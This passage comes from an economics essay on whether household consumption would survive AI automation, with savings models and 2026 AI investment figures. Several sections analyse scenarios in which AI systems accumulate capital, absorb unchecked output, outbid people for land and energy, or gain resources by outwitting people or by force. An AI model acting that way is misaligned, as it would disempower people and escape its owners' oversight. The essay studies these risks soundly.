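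These experiments cannot show how much of their budgets households would spend on human work in an economy dominated by AI. Participants bid small sums for single objects, in a world where most goods still involve people and most buyers still have wages. The survey evidence has a similar limit. Imas points out that the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and that the gap is wider for restaurants, entertainment and education. Trammell replied in the comments that rich and poor households today choose from the same range of products, so comparing them leaves out the effect of new inventions, which he thinks keep performers' share of spending negligible.

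Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall. He claims only that the relational sector, which he says employs nearly 50 million Americans today, will remain a substantial part of the economy. That is reasonable to expect while AI is making goods cheap but inventing few new ones. For the longer run, Trammell's argument is stronger. Even if Imas is right, people's earnings would depend, at least at first, on the tastes of those who own the machines, since the owners would have most of the money to spend on tutors and singers.

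### Stoppage, slump or different customers

The need for mass customers is unlikely to stop firms from automating, because a firm that keeps its workers pays the full cost but gets back only a small part of what they spend. A law or a tax could hold firms back.

A slump is possible, and Reich's worry is most justified during the transition. Jobs could disappear faster than owners, investors and governments increase their spending. Households that feared for their jobs might save more, which would worsen the shortfall in spending. If share prices then fell, the well-off would cut back too, and Hoham and Yang found that losses on assets reduce consumption far more than a moderate rise in unemployment does. But such a slump would be a failure to keep spending in line with what the economy could produce, and nothing about automation makes that failure permanent.

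The lasting effect would be on what firms make and whom they make it for. Revenue depends on how much money customers have, not on how many of them there are. A maker of cheap family cars could close while a builder of private aircraft expanded, with total sales unchanged. Horwich notes that airlines and hotels already advertise the growth of their premium business. People with no wages, capital or state support would still need food and housing, but firms would earn nothing by supplying them.

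## The view that spending will come to serve AI systems

So far every customer has been a person, whether a rich shareholder or a laid-off worker living on state payments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems could become customers too. Companies would keep producing more and selling it, but a shrinking share would be for people.

### From lost wages to lost influence

The argument starts with the fall in labour's share of income that Restrepo's theorem describes. Displaced workers found better jobs after earlier waves of automation, but Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect that this won't happen again. When calculators took over arithmetic, people still had to know what to calculate and why. If an AI system can do that too, displaced workers have no harder task to move up to.

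Competition then pushes firms to hand over decisions as well as work. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI system costs only the computing it runs on. Firms that employ people must also comply with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, few of which apply to AI. Once a job looks likely to disappear, neither workers nor employers want to pay for training in it, which speeds up the replacement of workers by AI. Households hand over some choices too, for example by buying what an AI system recommends.

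In the last step, firms come to serve whoever does the spending. People now influence firms by choosing what to buy, where to work and when to strike or boycott. An industry that most people refuse to work in could use AI instead, and a boycott by customers who account for 2% of sales would have little effect on a firm.

This last step needs more support than the others. A purchasing manager who orders steel for a shipyard does not consume the steel, and an AI system in the same job wouldn't either. Davidson's reply, that the profits still go to human owners, applies fully here. Markets would shift away from serving people only if AI systems could spend money on goals their owners don't share.

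Spending could come to serve AI systems through long chains of automated firms that trade with one another. Alexander (2016), in *Ascended Economy?*, imagines a maker of car batteries that replaces its inventor, its workers and its chief executive with software. An automated investment fund then buys the company, and its batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Two firms might even form a closed loop, in which one makes mining robots from steel and the other uses those robots to get steel.

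Alexander doubted that loops of companies that serve no one would form except by accident. The first companies have to sell to people, the next can sell to those companies, and nobody would pay to set up such a loop. But errors could build up along the chain. If each of a hundred companies passed on 99% of what the next one wanted, only about 37% of the original purpose would remain.

Owners might also deliberately give AI systems spending power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, suggests this could be a sensible business decision. If AI systems run a company well, its human owner might offer them "salaries", meaning permission to use some of the company's assets for the systems' own goals. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz expects competition to push owners further. He thinks someone who wants a result would do best to give an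 AI system that goal and let it gather resources freely, and that those who insisted on keeping control would lose to those who didn't.

A third possibility is that AI systems use up resources without anyone having agreed to it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds such a leak to a standard equation for the growth of an economy's capital:

growth of capital = Y − C − X − D

Capital grows by Y − C − D − X, where Y is output, C is human consumption, D is the wear and tear on existing capital, and X is the leak, meaning the output AI agents absorb in work that nobody has checked. Suppose output is 100, people consume 60 and wear and tear takes 15. Without a leak, capital grows by 25. A leak of 20 cuts that to 5, and a leak of 30 makes capital shrink by 5 unless people consume less. The economy may look healthy in the meantime because the agents score well on whatever their owners measure.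 Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that unchecked work would make the economy fragile and lead to a sudden breakdown. It also describes a stable case, in which output grows fast enough to cover both what the agents absorb and a large rise in human consumption.

None of these routes is open to most AI systems yet. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) notes that today's agents typically stop when a human operator stops supplying computing time and tools. An agent could keep running after that if it earned enough to pay for them itself.

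### What people would lose

Kulveit and colleagues point out that under relative disempowerment, where people stay well off but lose influence, the usual statistics would look excellent, showing fast growth and rapid technical progress. At the extreme, almost all activity would go into vast computing infrastructure and calculations that people could not understand, for goals that meant nothing to them. They consider this an enormous loss even if nobody's living standards fall, because people could no longer direct the economy's resources to their own ends.

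*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which spending comes to serve AI systems by legal means. Unionised robots enter the workforce in 2030 as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon do nearly all the work and also become the main consumers. People can then learn little about their own prosperity from share indices, because the biggest industries are those in which robots serve other robots.

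Absolute disempowerment, where people can't afford basic needs, could begin with AI systems outbidding people for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could make necessities more expensive even as total output grew. Firms might also find other business more profitable and stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on. At the same time, some pleasures could be very cheap, such as virtual worlds full of AI characters or drugs that produce pleasant moods. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which live in a system they neither understand nor influence.

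Higher prices for scarce resources are the more serious of these threats. A small share of spending doesn't by itself cause firms to abandon a market. The residents of Luxembourg account for far less than 1% of the world's spending, but their shops are well stocked. Firms stop supplying a market when customers can no longer cover the cost of production, and that cost depends on what others will pay for the same land and energy.

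### Counting AI systems as consumers

National accountants would not record any of this as a change in who consumes, because under their rules a company cannot consume. Most economic theory makes the same distinction. Korinek's 2018 conference talk, *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, summarizes it in two columns, one for people as agents, who absorb consumption, and one for machines as objects, which absorb investment.

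Jan Kulveit, who was lead author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, has since argued that the assumption that only people consume makes many economic models of advanced AI misleading. In those models, firms pursue profit only because it eventually reaches people, who spend it on things they want. He argues that if AI systems owned capital and had goals of their own, their spending on those goals would also be a final use of profit, so economists should count it as consumption.

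In the imaginary economy of 100 units described earlier, the 45 units spent on data centres that no person had asked for would count as consumption by AI systems. The accounts would then show AI systems consuming more than twice as much as households, which consumed 20 units.

It is hard to decide which purchases serve AI systems, because an invoice for a server doesn't show whose purposes it will be used for. Kulveit and colleagues propose two measures that might help: AI's share of GDP, separate from the shares of labour and capital, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. The second would be easier to collect, but it would include much spending that the systems' owners are happy with.

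Korinek treats people and machines alike from the start. Each kind of entity absorbs resources to maintain itself and to multiply, and each supplies work. Whether a machine is conscious or really wants anything makes no difference. In the simplest version, output is

Y = T^α × (work by people + work by machines)^(1 − α)

where T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land, and α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how important that resource is. An economy in which machines produce only for machines can run indefinitely on these terms. Korinek therefore rejects as a fallacy the idea that "humans are necessary to provide demand for goods".

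In the same model, machines can instead do much of the work and receive only their upkeep, while people collect their own wages and all the income from the fixed resource. Korinek says these machines might be "emancipated but broke", which is close to Davidson's hope that competition among AI systems would leave them nothing to save. So the model shows that an economy can function without human customers, but not that this is likely. The outcome depends on who has a claim to the fixed resource. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, another talk from 2018, Korinek lists ways machines could gain such a claim. They might start with some property, or accumulate it because they are more productive or more patient than people. Outside the market, they might outwit people or use force.

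### Two economies side by side

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, economists in Warsaw and Vienna, describe what might follow if AI systems accumulated property. They define transformative AI as software that enables machines to do every economically valuable task better than people. Their main scenarios assume that people own the AI. In another, which they call a dual economy, AI systems control the proceeds of their own work, either because companies let them or because they take control.

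AI systems then buy machines, buildings and computing hardware, while people keep the property they already have. The economists call the AI-owned fraction of physical capital ζ. People's income from capital, before tax, is

(1 − ζ) × r × K

where K is the total stock of capital and r is what each unit of it earns in a year. It makes no difference in their equations whether the missing part goes to an AI system or to foreign shareholders. Growiec and colleagues expect ζ to approach one over time. The AI economy would boom and become increasingly self-contained, while the older human economy grew slowly beside it. Inequality among people might even decline, though they would all be falling behind together.

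This outcome does not require theft. But the economists only expect it and do not derive it. They deliberately leave people's preferences and the structure of markets unspecified, so their equations do not determine how much humans and AI systems each save. They also assume that AI systems gain control of their earnings, and that the human economy keeps using human thinking, with AI at most as a tool.

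Growiec and colleagues infer the decline in human ownership from people's vanishing share of the thinking. Yet in their own model of an economy with transformative AI, thinking earns almost nothing in the long run. Because software is easy to copy, hardware becomes the bottleneck, and physical capital's share of income approaches 100%. People who owned data centres could rent them to the AI economy and earn the same return as any other owner.

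For ζ to approach one, AI-owned capital must therefore keep growing faster than human-owned capital. Suppose AI systems begin with 1% of all capital. If their holdings grow by 20% a year and people's by 5%, AI systems own half after about 34 years. If people's holdings grow by 15%, it takes about 108 years, and if both grow by 20%, AI systems' share stays at 1%. Even a small difference in growth rates is enough if it is permanent, but there has to be some cause that sustains it.

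### A small share of a very large economy

Even if ζ rises towards one, people's income can keep growing, because K may grow faster than their share of it shrinks. Many people who expect AI systems to dominate the economy therefore aren't alarmed. In a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Matthew Barnett objects to calling it "disempowerment" if people receive less than 1% of income but have a high standard of living. Barnett considers this outcome acceptable and roughly the default.

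Arithmetic can support this view. Suppose output grows by 20% a year for 30 years, to about 237 times its starting level, while the human share of spending falls from 70% to 1%. Suppose also that the population stays the same and that buyers divide 100 hectares of land in proportion to their spending.

| | At the start | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 23,738 |
| Human share of spending | 70% | 1% |
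| Human consumption | 70 | 237 |
| Land that people use | 70 hectares | 1 hectare |

People consume about 3.4 times as much as before, which is growth of a little over 4% a year, a rate most governments would welcome. But their consumption rises in this example only because output grows so fast. If output grew by 10% a year instead, it would rise about 17-fold, and human consumption would fall by three-quarters.

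The last row of the table shows the effect of a fixed supply of land, which doesn't grow even when factories can make 237 times as many goods. To feed the same population from the land that people still had, farmers would need to grow 70 times as much on each hectare. They might do so indoors with artificial light, but that takes energy, which AI systems also use.

People could choose to spend more of their income on land, but that would help only a little. If land rents take 5% of all spending, rents per hectare rise 237-fold over the 30 years, while people's spending rises 3.4-fold. Even if people spent everything they had on land and AI systems still spent 5%, people would get about a sixth of the land.

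### When land and energy become dearer

Cheap goods do not always make scarce resources expensive. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works out when they do, using a model with three things to buy. One is a good that automated factories make, one is a resource in fixed supply such as land, and the third is a general resource that people can consume directly or turn into the automated good. If all buyers value land and the general resource in the same proportions,

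total land rent = (β/γ) × (M − E)

where M is the stock of the general resource, E is how much of it goes into automated goods, and β and γ are the weights that buyers put on land and on the general resource.

If β and γ are equal, M is 100 and spending on automated goods (E) is 40, land rent is 60. If factories then become much more productive and buyers soon have all the goods they want, E might fall to 10, and rent would rise to 90 because buyers have more left to spend on land. If the cheaper goods instead lead them to buy so many more that E rises to 60, rent falls to 40. In Song's model, automation therefore raises rents only when it reduces total spending on automated goods, however cheap each item becomes.

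This counts against any general claim that AI must drive up the price of land. But the factories in Song's model need no land, unlike data centres and power stations. An AI system that kept buying more computing would therefore add to the demand for land, even if it bought only automated goods.

Another of Song's results is closer to the concern raised by Kulveit and colleagues. When purchasing power moves from one buyer to another, the price of land rises if the recipient spends a larger share of each extra dollar on land than the previous holder did. Song does not model AI systems as buyers, but the result would apply to them. If income moved from people who would have spent it on clothes and concerts to AI systems that spent it on sites for solar panels, land would become more expensive. Land might become cheaper if the AI systems spent the income on better software instead.

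Owning land also protects people more than the table suggests. In Song's model, a group's share of the land it can use is

(1 − δ) × its share of other purchasing power + δ × its share of land ownership

where δ is land's share of spending on land and the general resource together. If people had 1% of other purchasing power but still owned 70% of the land, and δ were 5%, they could use about 4.5% of it. If δ were one half, they could use 35.5%, because high rents would make them rich. A fall to 1% is possible only if people have sold or lost nearly all their land. The model has no passage of time, so it doesn't show whether people would hold on to their land once AI systems offered enormous sums for it.

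People who own nothing face the worst prospects. In Korinek's model, machines multiply until each one earns just enough to cover its upkeep, and a person's wage depends on how much they can do compared with a machine. If a machine costs as much to maintain as a person and does ten times the work, the person earns a tenth of what they need to live on.

Korinek finds three conditions under which people escape this as machines improve: first, machines receive only their upkeep and people keep everything else; second, machines have no use for the fixed resources that human goods require; third, machines need something that only human workers can help make. Full automation rules out the third by definition. The second is hard to believe for energy, although Growiec and colleagues mention that some people expect the AI economy to operate in space. That leaves the first, which depends on who owns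 what. Korinek's conclusion assumes that machines can multiply as long as this is profitable, so it describes the eventual outcome, not how soon people would feel it.

### Would a growing AI share be bad?

Some critics think Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing a kind of control that people never had. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, asks when humans were ever in charge. He observes that one person has almost no bargaining power against the rest of society acting together, but that society rarely gangs up on anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) similarly argues that nobody today controls the world's economy, culture and technology, and that values have changed drastically over the centuries without anyone deciding that they should.

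Mowshowitz replies that people never needed anyone to be in overall control, because governments and companies relied on them to work and fight and so had to keep them alive and fairly cooperative. People could also bring down governments and companies that failed badly enough. This protection would disappear if AI systems did the work instead, even if they didn't plot together against anyone. This is a good answer to Cowen, whose examples all come from societies that depended on human labour.

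Some people also welcome the change on moral grounds. Aristocrats lost most of their influence in the industrial revolution, but many still lived well, and nearly everyone else gained. They argue that if AI systems can have lives that go well or badly, the growth in these systems' share of wealth might be as good as the rise of the middle class, provided it came about through trade and law. People could live off what they own, as pensioners do today.

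The comparison with aristocrats fails because AI systems don't need food or housing. Factory owners and their workers did, so an economy that served them also made the things aristocrats needed. It is also unclear whether AI systems can benefit from anything. If they can't, most of the economy would benefit nobody, like the self-contained economy that Alexander describes as efficient and "utterly pointless".

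Davidson and others distinguish who decides from who benefits. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that AI systems with the right aims might decide better than people, who can be selfish and closed-minded. Refusing to hand over decisions could then be a serious mistake. An essay in Forethought's newsletter makes a similar argument, that the danger is handing over to the wrong kind of AI rather than handing over at all. If they are right, AI systems could make every purchase while all spending still served people. This is a gap in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because their warning signs include decisions by AI systems whether or not those decisions serve people.

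Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would let the process run that far. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes the problem worse. People have historically organised against technologies that threatened them, and he expects AI to provoke serious social conflict, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies that profit from AI to use their money to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička's argument is a reason to think people are less likely to become irrelevant smoothly, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Resistance would presumably have a better chance while the economy still needed people's work.

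*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines what people could insist on later by modelling people and AI systems as two parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. Suppose AI makes each unit of resources 100 times as productive in human hands. In the model, people then need only 1% of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. This is the most favourable form of the small-share argument, since people who received 2% would be better off than they are today.

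But bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if talks broke down. For people, that could be less than they had before AI, because they might lose land and energy to a competitor they could not stop. In Mohseni's model, AI systems that care nothing for people and no longer need anything from them would concede 1% only if people could otherwise do damage worth more than 1% of everything the systems could produce.

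Mohseni assumes that this kind of leverage fades as AI becomes more capable, since the same damage matters less to a richer opponent. But the share people need also falls as AI makes their resources more productive, so the outcome depends on whether their leverage or the share they need falls faster. Mohseni also cites Barnett's counterargument that AI systems that don't need people would have less reason to harm them. This is plausible while people and AI systems want different things, but much less so when both want the same land.

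## How much of their income owners would reinvest

Household consumption could fall to a small share of the economy's output even if people owned everything and AI systems had no goals of their own. This would happen if owners chose to spend most of their profits on more robots and data centres.

How much owners reinvest depends on how impatient they are, how much they earn by waiting, and how much they would enjoy being richer later. Economists have a standard way of combining these factors, but the result depends heavily on one number, and their estimates of it conflict.

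### A model of owners and machines

In Restrepo's equation, human work becomes a negligible part of production as computing power grows. What remains is the simplest growth model that economists use:

Y = A × K

K is the stock of productive capital, such as robots, chips and power stations, and A is each unit's yearly output. The millionth robot adds as much as the first, because robots no longer need workers to operate them. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a theoretical paper in which automation advances as data accumulates, derives roughly this equation when it assumes that people can build up capital and that all tasks are alike.

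The owners' choice depends on three more numbers. Depreciation, d, is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Impatience, p, is how much less owners value a satisfaction because it comes a year later. The third, h, is how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person consumes more. Doubling someone's consumption halves the satisfaction they get from one more unit if h is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if h is 2.

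An owner who gives up a unit of consumption earns A − d on it each year. Waiting has two costs. One is impatience. The other is that the owner will be richer by then, so an extra unit will mean less. If consumption grows at a rate g, this second cost is h × g a year. Owners save up to the point where the reward equals the two costs together:

A − d = p + h × g

This is the Ramsey rule, which governments also use to weigh future benefits against present ones. Rearranged, it gives the growth rate:

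g = (A − d − p) / h

Owners must spend d × K on replacing old capital and g × K on adding new capital. They consume the rest, so

consumption share = 1 − (g + d) / A

If A = 0.30, d = 0.05 and p = 0.02, an owner with 100 units of capital produces 30 units a year and uses 5 of them to replace worn-out capital. If h is 1, the owner invests another 23 in new capital and consumes 2, about 7% of output. If h is 2, the owner invests 11.5 in new capital and consumes 13.5, or 45% of output.

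A return of 25% after depreciation is far above what capital usually earns today, but it is not excessive for an economy in which machines can build more machines. Cunningham's draft essay *Taking AGI Literally* starts from 100 million AI systems that can each replace a worker and assumes that their number doubles every year. In a textbook model, output then grows by about a third a year at first, and by close to 100% a year once other capital catches up.

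Higher returns do not push every owner towards saving more:

| h | Growth when A = 0.30 | Consumption share when A = 0.30 | Consumption share when A = 1 | Consumption share as A rises without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 7% | 2% | 0% |
| 1.25 | 18.4% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 15.3% | 32% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 45% | 49% | 50% |

When A is very large, depreciation and impatience are small by comparison, so growth is close to A/h and owners reinvest a fraction 1/h of output. The last column shows the remaining share, 1 − 1/h.

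A higher return makes saving more rewarding, but it also makes owners richer in future, which gives them less reason to save now. At h = 1 the two effects cancel, and owners consume 2% of their wealth a year whatever the return. Output per unit of wealth rises with A, so the consumption share, p/A, falls towards zero as A grows. When h is below 1, the first effect is stronger, and the formula can give a negative share. The model then has no best plan, because the owner could improve any plan by postponing a little more consumption. With h at two-thirds and p at 2%, this happens once the net return exceeds 6%.

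A low consumption share does not imply hardship in this model. The owner with h = 1 starts out consuming about a seventh as much as the owner with h = 2, but the first owner's capital grows twice as fast, and within twenty years that owner consumes more.

In the model, an owner who already has almost everything they want has a very high h, and so has little reason to accumulate. With h high enough, growth nearly stops and the owner consumes 83% of output in this example. This also contradicts the common intuition that rich people reinvest because they have run out of things to buy. If contented billionaires go on reinvesting, they must want something other than later consumption, such as status, power or a legacy.

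### How fast extra consumption loses its value

If h is 2, owners who earned enormous returns would still consume about half of output. If h is 1 or less, they would consume almost none. Some recent estimates of h are above 1 and others are below.

The UK Treasury commissioned a review of the figures it uses to value future benefits. In that review, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) put the likely British range for h at 1 to 1.5. They recommended raising the Treasury's figure from 1 to 1.25 and keeping impatience at 0.5% a year. With those recommended values and the same A and d as before, households would consume 18% of output.

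The *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* reports the economist Partha Dasgupta's finding that very low impatience combined with positive returns can require extremely high saving from the present generation, even when later generations will be richer. Mancur Olson and Martin Bailey made the related argument that providing for an ever-expanding future can leave too little for present consumption. All three saw this as a problem for theories that give all generations equal weight. The review was about how a government should treat future generations, and shareholders may treat their own money differently, but a fund with very patient trustees could actually save at such high rates.

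Studies of behaviour usually estimate the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people shift spending between years when returns change. In this model it equals 1/h. Havranek (2015), in *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, examined 2,735 estimates from 169 studies and found that researchers too often discard negative and insignificant results, which raises the average estimate by about 0.5. In a draft of the paper, Havranek concluded that values above 0.8 do not fit most of the evidence. That would put h at 1.25 or more.

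However, the owners of an automated economy may differ from the average household. Havranek, Irsova and Rusnak found systematically higher elasticities, and so lower values of h, in studies of rich households and people who own financial assets.

Two studies of Norwegian taxes point in opposite directions. Ring compared households in neighboring areas with sharply different annual wealth taxes. Households that faced more tax saved more, which suggests that h is above 1. But most of the extra savings came from earning more at work, which owners couldn't do in an economy without wages.

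*Tax News and Intertemporal Substitution* (Holm, Jamilov and colleagues, 2026) studies how firm owners in Norway responded to news of a tax increase. In 2004 Norway announced that it would raise the tax rate on dividends by 28 percentage points in 2006. Affected households spent more after the announcement and less once the tax took effect. If h were above 1, the prospect of lower returns should have made them save more at once. The paper estimates an elasticity of 1.5, which makes h about 0.67. An earlier version (Holm and Jamilov, 2024), which used households without dividend income for comparison, estimated about 1.6.

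The firm owners resemble the people who would own most of an automated economy more than the average household does, so their behaviour deserves more weight. But the evidence on them comes from one tax change in one country, and they expected ordinary returns and ordinary lifespans. Nobody has observed how families save when they can earn 25% a year for decades. The published estimates are consistent with owners consuming anywhere from almost none of output to about a third of it, or 45% if h is as high as 2.

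### Why persistent savers would pull ahead

The model assumes all owners are alike. Trammell and Patel argue that differences between owners would matter more and more, because whoever saved most would come to own nearly everything.

In the past, they say, when the rich saved more, the extra machinery lowered returns and raised wages, which partly offset the rise in inequality. This stops once machines no longer need workers. A family that always reinvests more of its income than its neighbours then keeps getting richer relative to them, even if everyone earns the same return.

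If a group that owns 99% of all wealth earns 20% a year and consumes half its return, its wealth grows by 10% a year. If a second group owns the other 1%, earns the same return and consumes a twentieth of it, its wealth grows by 19% a year.

| Year | Second group's share of wealth | First group's share of consumption | Consumption as a share of all income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99.9% | 50% |
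| 58 | about half | 91% | 28% |
| 88 | 91% | 49% | 9% |
| 117 | 99% | 9% | 5% |

After about 58 years the groups are equally rich, but the first still does about 91% of the consuming. Shops would have noticed little change in their customers, while makers of robots and chips would already get most of their new orders from the second group. The first group's consumption also grows, reaching about 250 times its starting level by year 58.

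The arithmetic is the same whether the second group consists of patient families, charitable foundations or AI systems. If AI systems wanted to accumulate wealth and the law let them, higher saving alone could sustain the gap in growth rates that Growiec and colleagues' dual economy depends on.

Current limits on saving would not prevent this either. American foundations must generally spend 5% of their assets a year, though Trammell and Patel note ways around the rule. At a 20% return, a foundation that followed the rule would still grow by 15% a year, compared with 10% for the first group.

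Trammell and Patel expect wealth to accumulate with people who save a lot, but they think it also helps to start out rich, to bind oneself and one's heirs to the same habits, and to take the right amount of risk. The Kelly rule, a formula for how much to stake on a favourable gamble, gives the right amount. If a bet has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it, the rule is to stake 20% of one's wealth each round. Wealth then typically grows by about 2% a round, compared with less than 1% for someone who stakes 5%. Someone who stakes half typically loses about 3% a round. If everyone saves at the same rate and has access to the same investments, people who roughly follow the rule almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth.

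The Kelly rule suits someone whose aversion to risk is 1 on the usual scale, but many investors seem to be more cautious. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 estimates and finds an average of about 1 in economics but between 2 and 7 in finance, after correcting for selective publication. A minority of bolder investors could therefore grow their wealth faster than the rest, although some of them would go bust.

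The outcome depends on whether these habits last. Rich families have often spent their fortunes within a few generations, and the second group's heirs might do the same. Trammell and Patel expect heirs to face tighter restrictions on spending in an automated economy, because a family that spent its capital could never rebuild it from wages. Trusts already let people leave money to descendants without giving them the right to spend it quickly.

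### Objections to endless accumulation

Albrecht disputes that capital could grow without limit. Investors will keep adding machines only if the return covers depreciation and their own impatience, and for growth to be unlimited, this would have to hold however large the capital stock became. Rapid progress raises the return they need because it makes equipment obsolete. Albrecht suggests that cutting-edge AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year. If investors also required 3% a year to compensate for waiting, each new machine would have to yield 33% a year. If returns ever fell below that, capital would stop growing.

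That would limit how far savers could pull ahead, but it need not restore the consumption share, because an economy that runs on short-lived chips must devote much of its output to replacing them even when it isn't growing. If accumulation stopped when capital received 80% of income, a level that Albrecht considers possible, and capital yielded 33% a year before depreciation, the economy would produce about 0.41 units of output per unit of capital. Replacing obsolete machines would take 0.30 units, leaving households to consume the remaining 27% of output. If capital wore out at only 5% a year and still yielded 3% after depreciation, they would consume half.

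The same progress that makes old chips obsolete also makes new ones more productive, as Albrecht acknowledges. Whether growth continues depends on which effect is stronger. Cunningham, who expects extremely fast growth after full automation, agrees that land, energy and minerals would eventually limit it.

Mowshowitz accepts that savers would grow richer relative to everyone else if all of Trammell and Patel's assumptions held, but thinks they leave out the most important savers, AI systems. He argues that AI systems told to seek the best returns would get them, and would therefore end up with the capital if they could own it. In a comment on the essay, Kulveit likewise expected the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero. Trammell and Patel assume that the owners are human and ask how wealth would be distributed among them, so their argument does not refute this prediction.

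The economist Tom Holden, whose view Mowshowitz summarizes, objects that inequality matters in consumption, not in wealth. The comparison of the two groups partly supports this, because people who own half of everything but consume a tenth of it leave plenty for others. But those owners also decide how half the economy's capital is used. Mowshowitz counters that people are often right to fear concentrated wealth because it turns into power.

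### Automation that pays for itself

The discussion so far assumes that owners receive all the income. During the transition to that point, workers would still earn and save something, and part of their savings would pay for the machines that replace them. If automation cut wages quickly, workers would have less to save, which could leave too little money for further automation.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when this dependence ends. Their model has physical capital, human workers and "artificial labour", which is AI that does a worker's job but that firms can own and multiply like machinery. Each earns income according to what it adds to output. In their model, "automation breakaway" happens when the owners of capital and artificial labour save enough on their own to maintain the whole system and automate further.

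If those owners all save the same fraction s of their income, their saving is

s × [α + (1 − α) × q] × Y

where α is physical capital's share of output and q is artificial labour's share of the rest. Breakaway happens when this covers the investment that continued automation requires.

Suppose output is 100, with 40 going to physical capital, 30 to artificial labour and 30 to workers. Owners receive the first two shares, 70 in total, and save 40% of that, or 28. Workers save 10% of their 30, or 3. If continued automation costs 30, the combined saving of 31 can fund it, but owners' saving alone cannot.

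Firms then automate more jobs, some of them badly, and output falls to 96. Physical capital receives 38.4, artificial labour 43.2 and workers 14.4. The owners now save 32.6. If automating further still costs no more than that, automation no longer needs workers' savings, even though output has fallen. Edhan and Hellman prove more generally that a shift of income towards owners can sustain automation even when one more step of it reduces output. For breakaway to last, each further step must raise owners' saving by at least as much as it raises the cost of automating further.

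Breakaway can come well before full automation, so workers might still be doing many jobs when their savings stop mattering. Total wages may shrink because people do fewer of the jobs, even if average pay in the remaining ones holds steady or rises.

The consumption share in the example also falls only from 69% to about 65%, because owners still consume most of their income. Breakaway removes one reason to expect automation to stall, but it doesn't imply that owners will reinvest all of their income.

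The paper is purely theoretical and does not estimate how close any country is to breakaway. This part of its analysis also assumes a fixed saving rate for each kind of income, but the Norwegian firm owners changed their spending markedly when they expected a different return.

### What AI companies invest today

The current investment boom is large by historical standards, though small next to household spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expected to invest about $650 billion in 2026, up from $359 billion in 2025 and $31 billion a decade ago, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). By May, the largest cloud companies planned to spend more than $700 billion, according to Ehsan's *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (2026). That is about 2% of American GDP, although some of the money goes to sites abroad or to things other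 than AI.

A Brookings Institution paper expects more spending on AI infrastructure. Its central case, as reported in EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), is $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That averages 3.63% of GDP a year, a larger share than in two earlier American infrastructure booms. Even if all of it came out of household consumption, the consumption share would fall from 68% to about 64%, so the growth model's 7% applies to a very different economy.

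So far the money has mainly displaced other investment. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) notes that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that firms in some places cannot find construction workers. Rainey reported that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter of 2026, while housing investment fell by 3.3%. Building fewer homes now will leave households with less housing to consume later.

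Imports have absorbed much of the rest. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that AI investment and AI-related imports had roughly equal and opposite effects on growth that quarter.

Household consumption has kept growing, partly because of AI. Baker attributes its strength largely to gains in share prices, so some shareholders are already spending wealth that AI has yet to produce. This spending can fall quickly if share prices do. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market* that inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled in September.

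The companies' own results show that investment is well above AI revenue. According to Ehsan, Amazon invested $44.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet $35.7 billion and Microsoft $30.9 billion. Microsoft's AI revenue had passed $37 billion a year, which would cover less than a third of its capital spending at that pace, before any running costs, though some of that capital spending serves Microsoft's other businesses. Google Cloud had a backlog of more than $460 billion in services that customers had signed up for but Google had not yet delivered. Such contracts make the investment look safer, but when the customer is another AI company, its ability to pay depends on sales it has yet to make.

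S&P Global (2026) found that capital spending at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft was outpacing revenues and pushing them towards debt. They planned to spend $495 billion in 2026, 61% more than in 2025 and six times as much as in 2020. Companies that borrow use other people's savings, including households'. AI revenue alone therefore does not yet pay for the expansion of AI, though Edhan and Hellman's test for breakaway covers the savings of all owners of capital, not just AI companies.

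None of this shows how much owners would reinvest in an automated economy, because companies today still build data centres to meet demand from firms that mostly serve people.

### Consumption later or never

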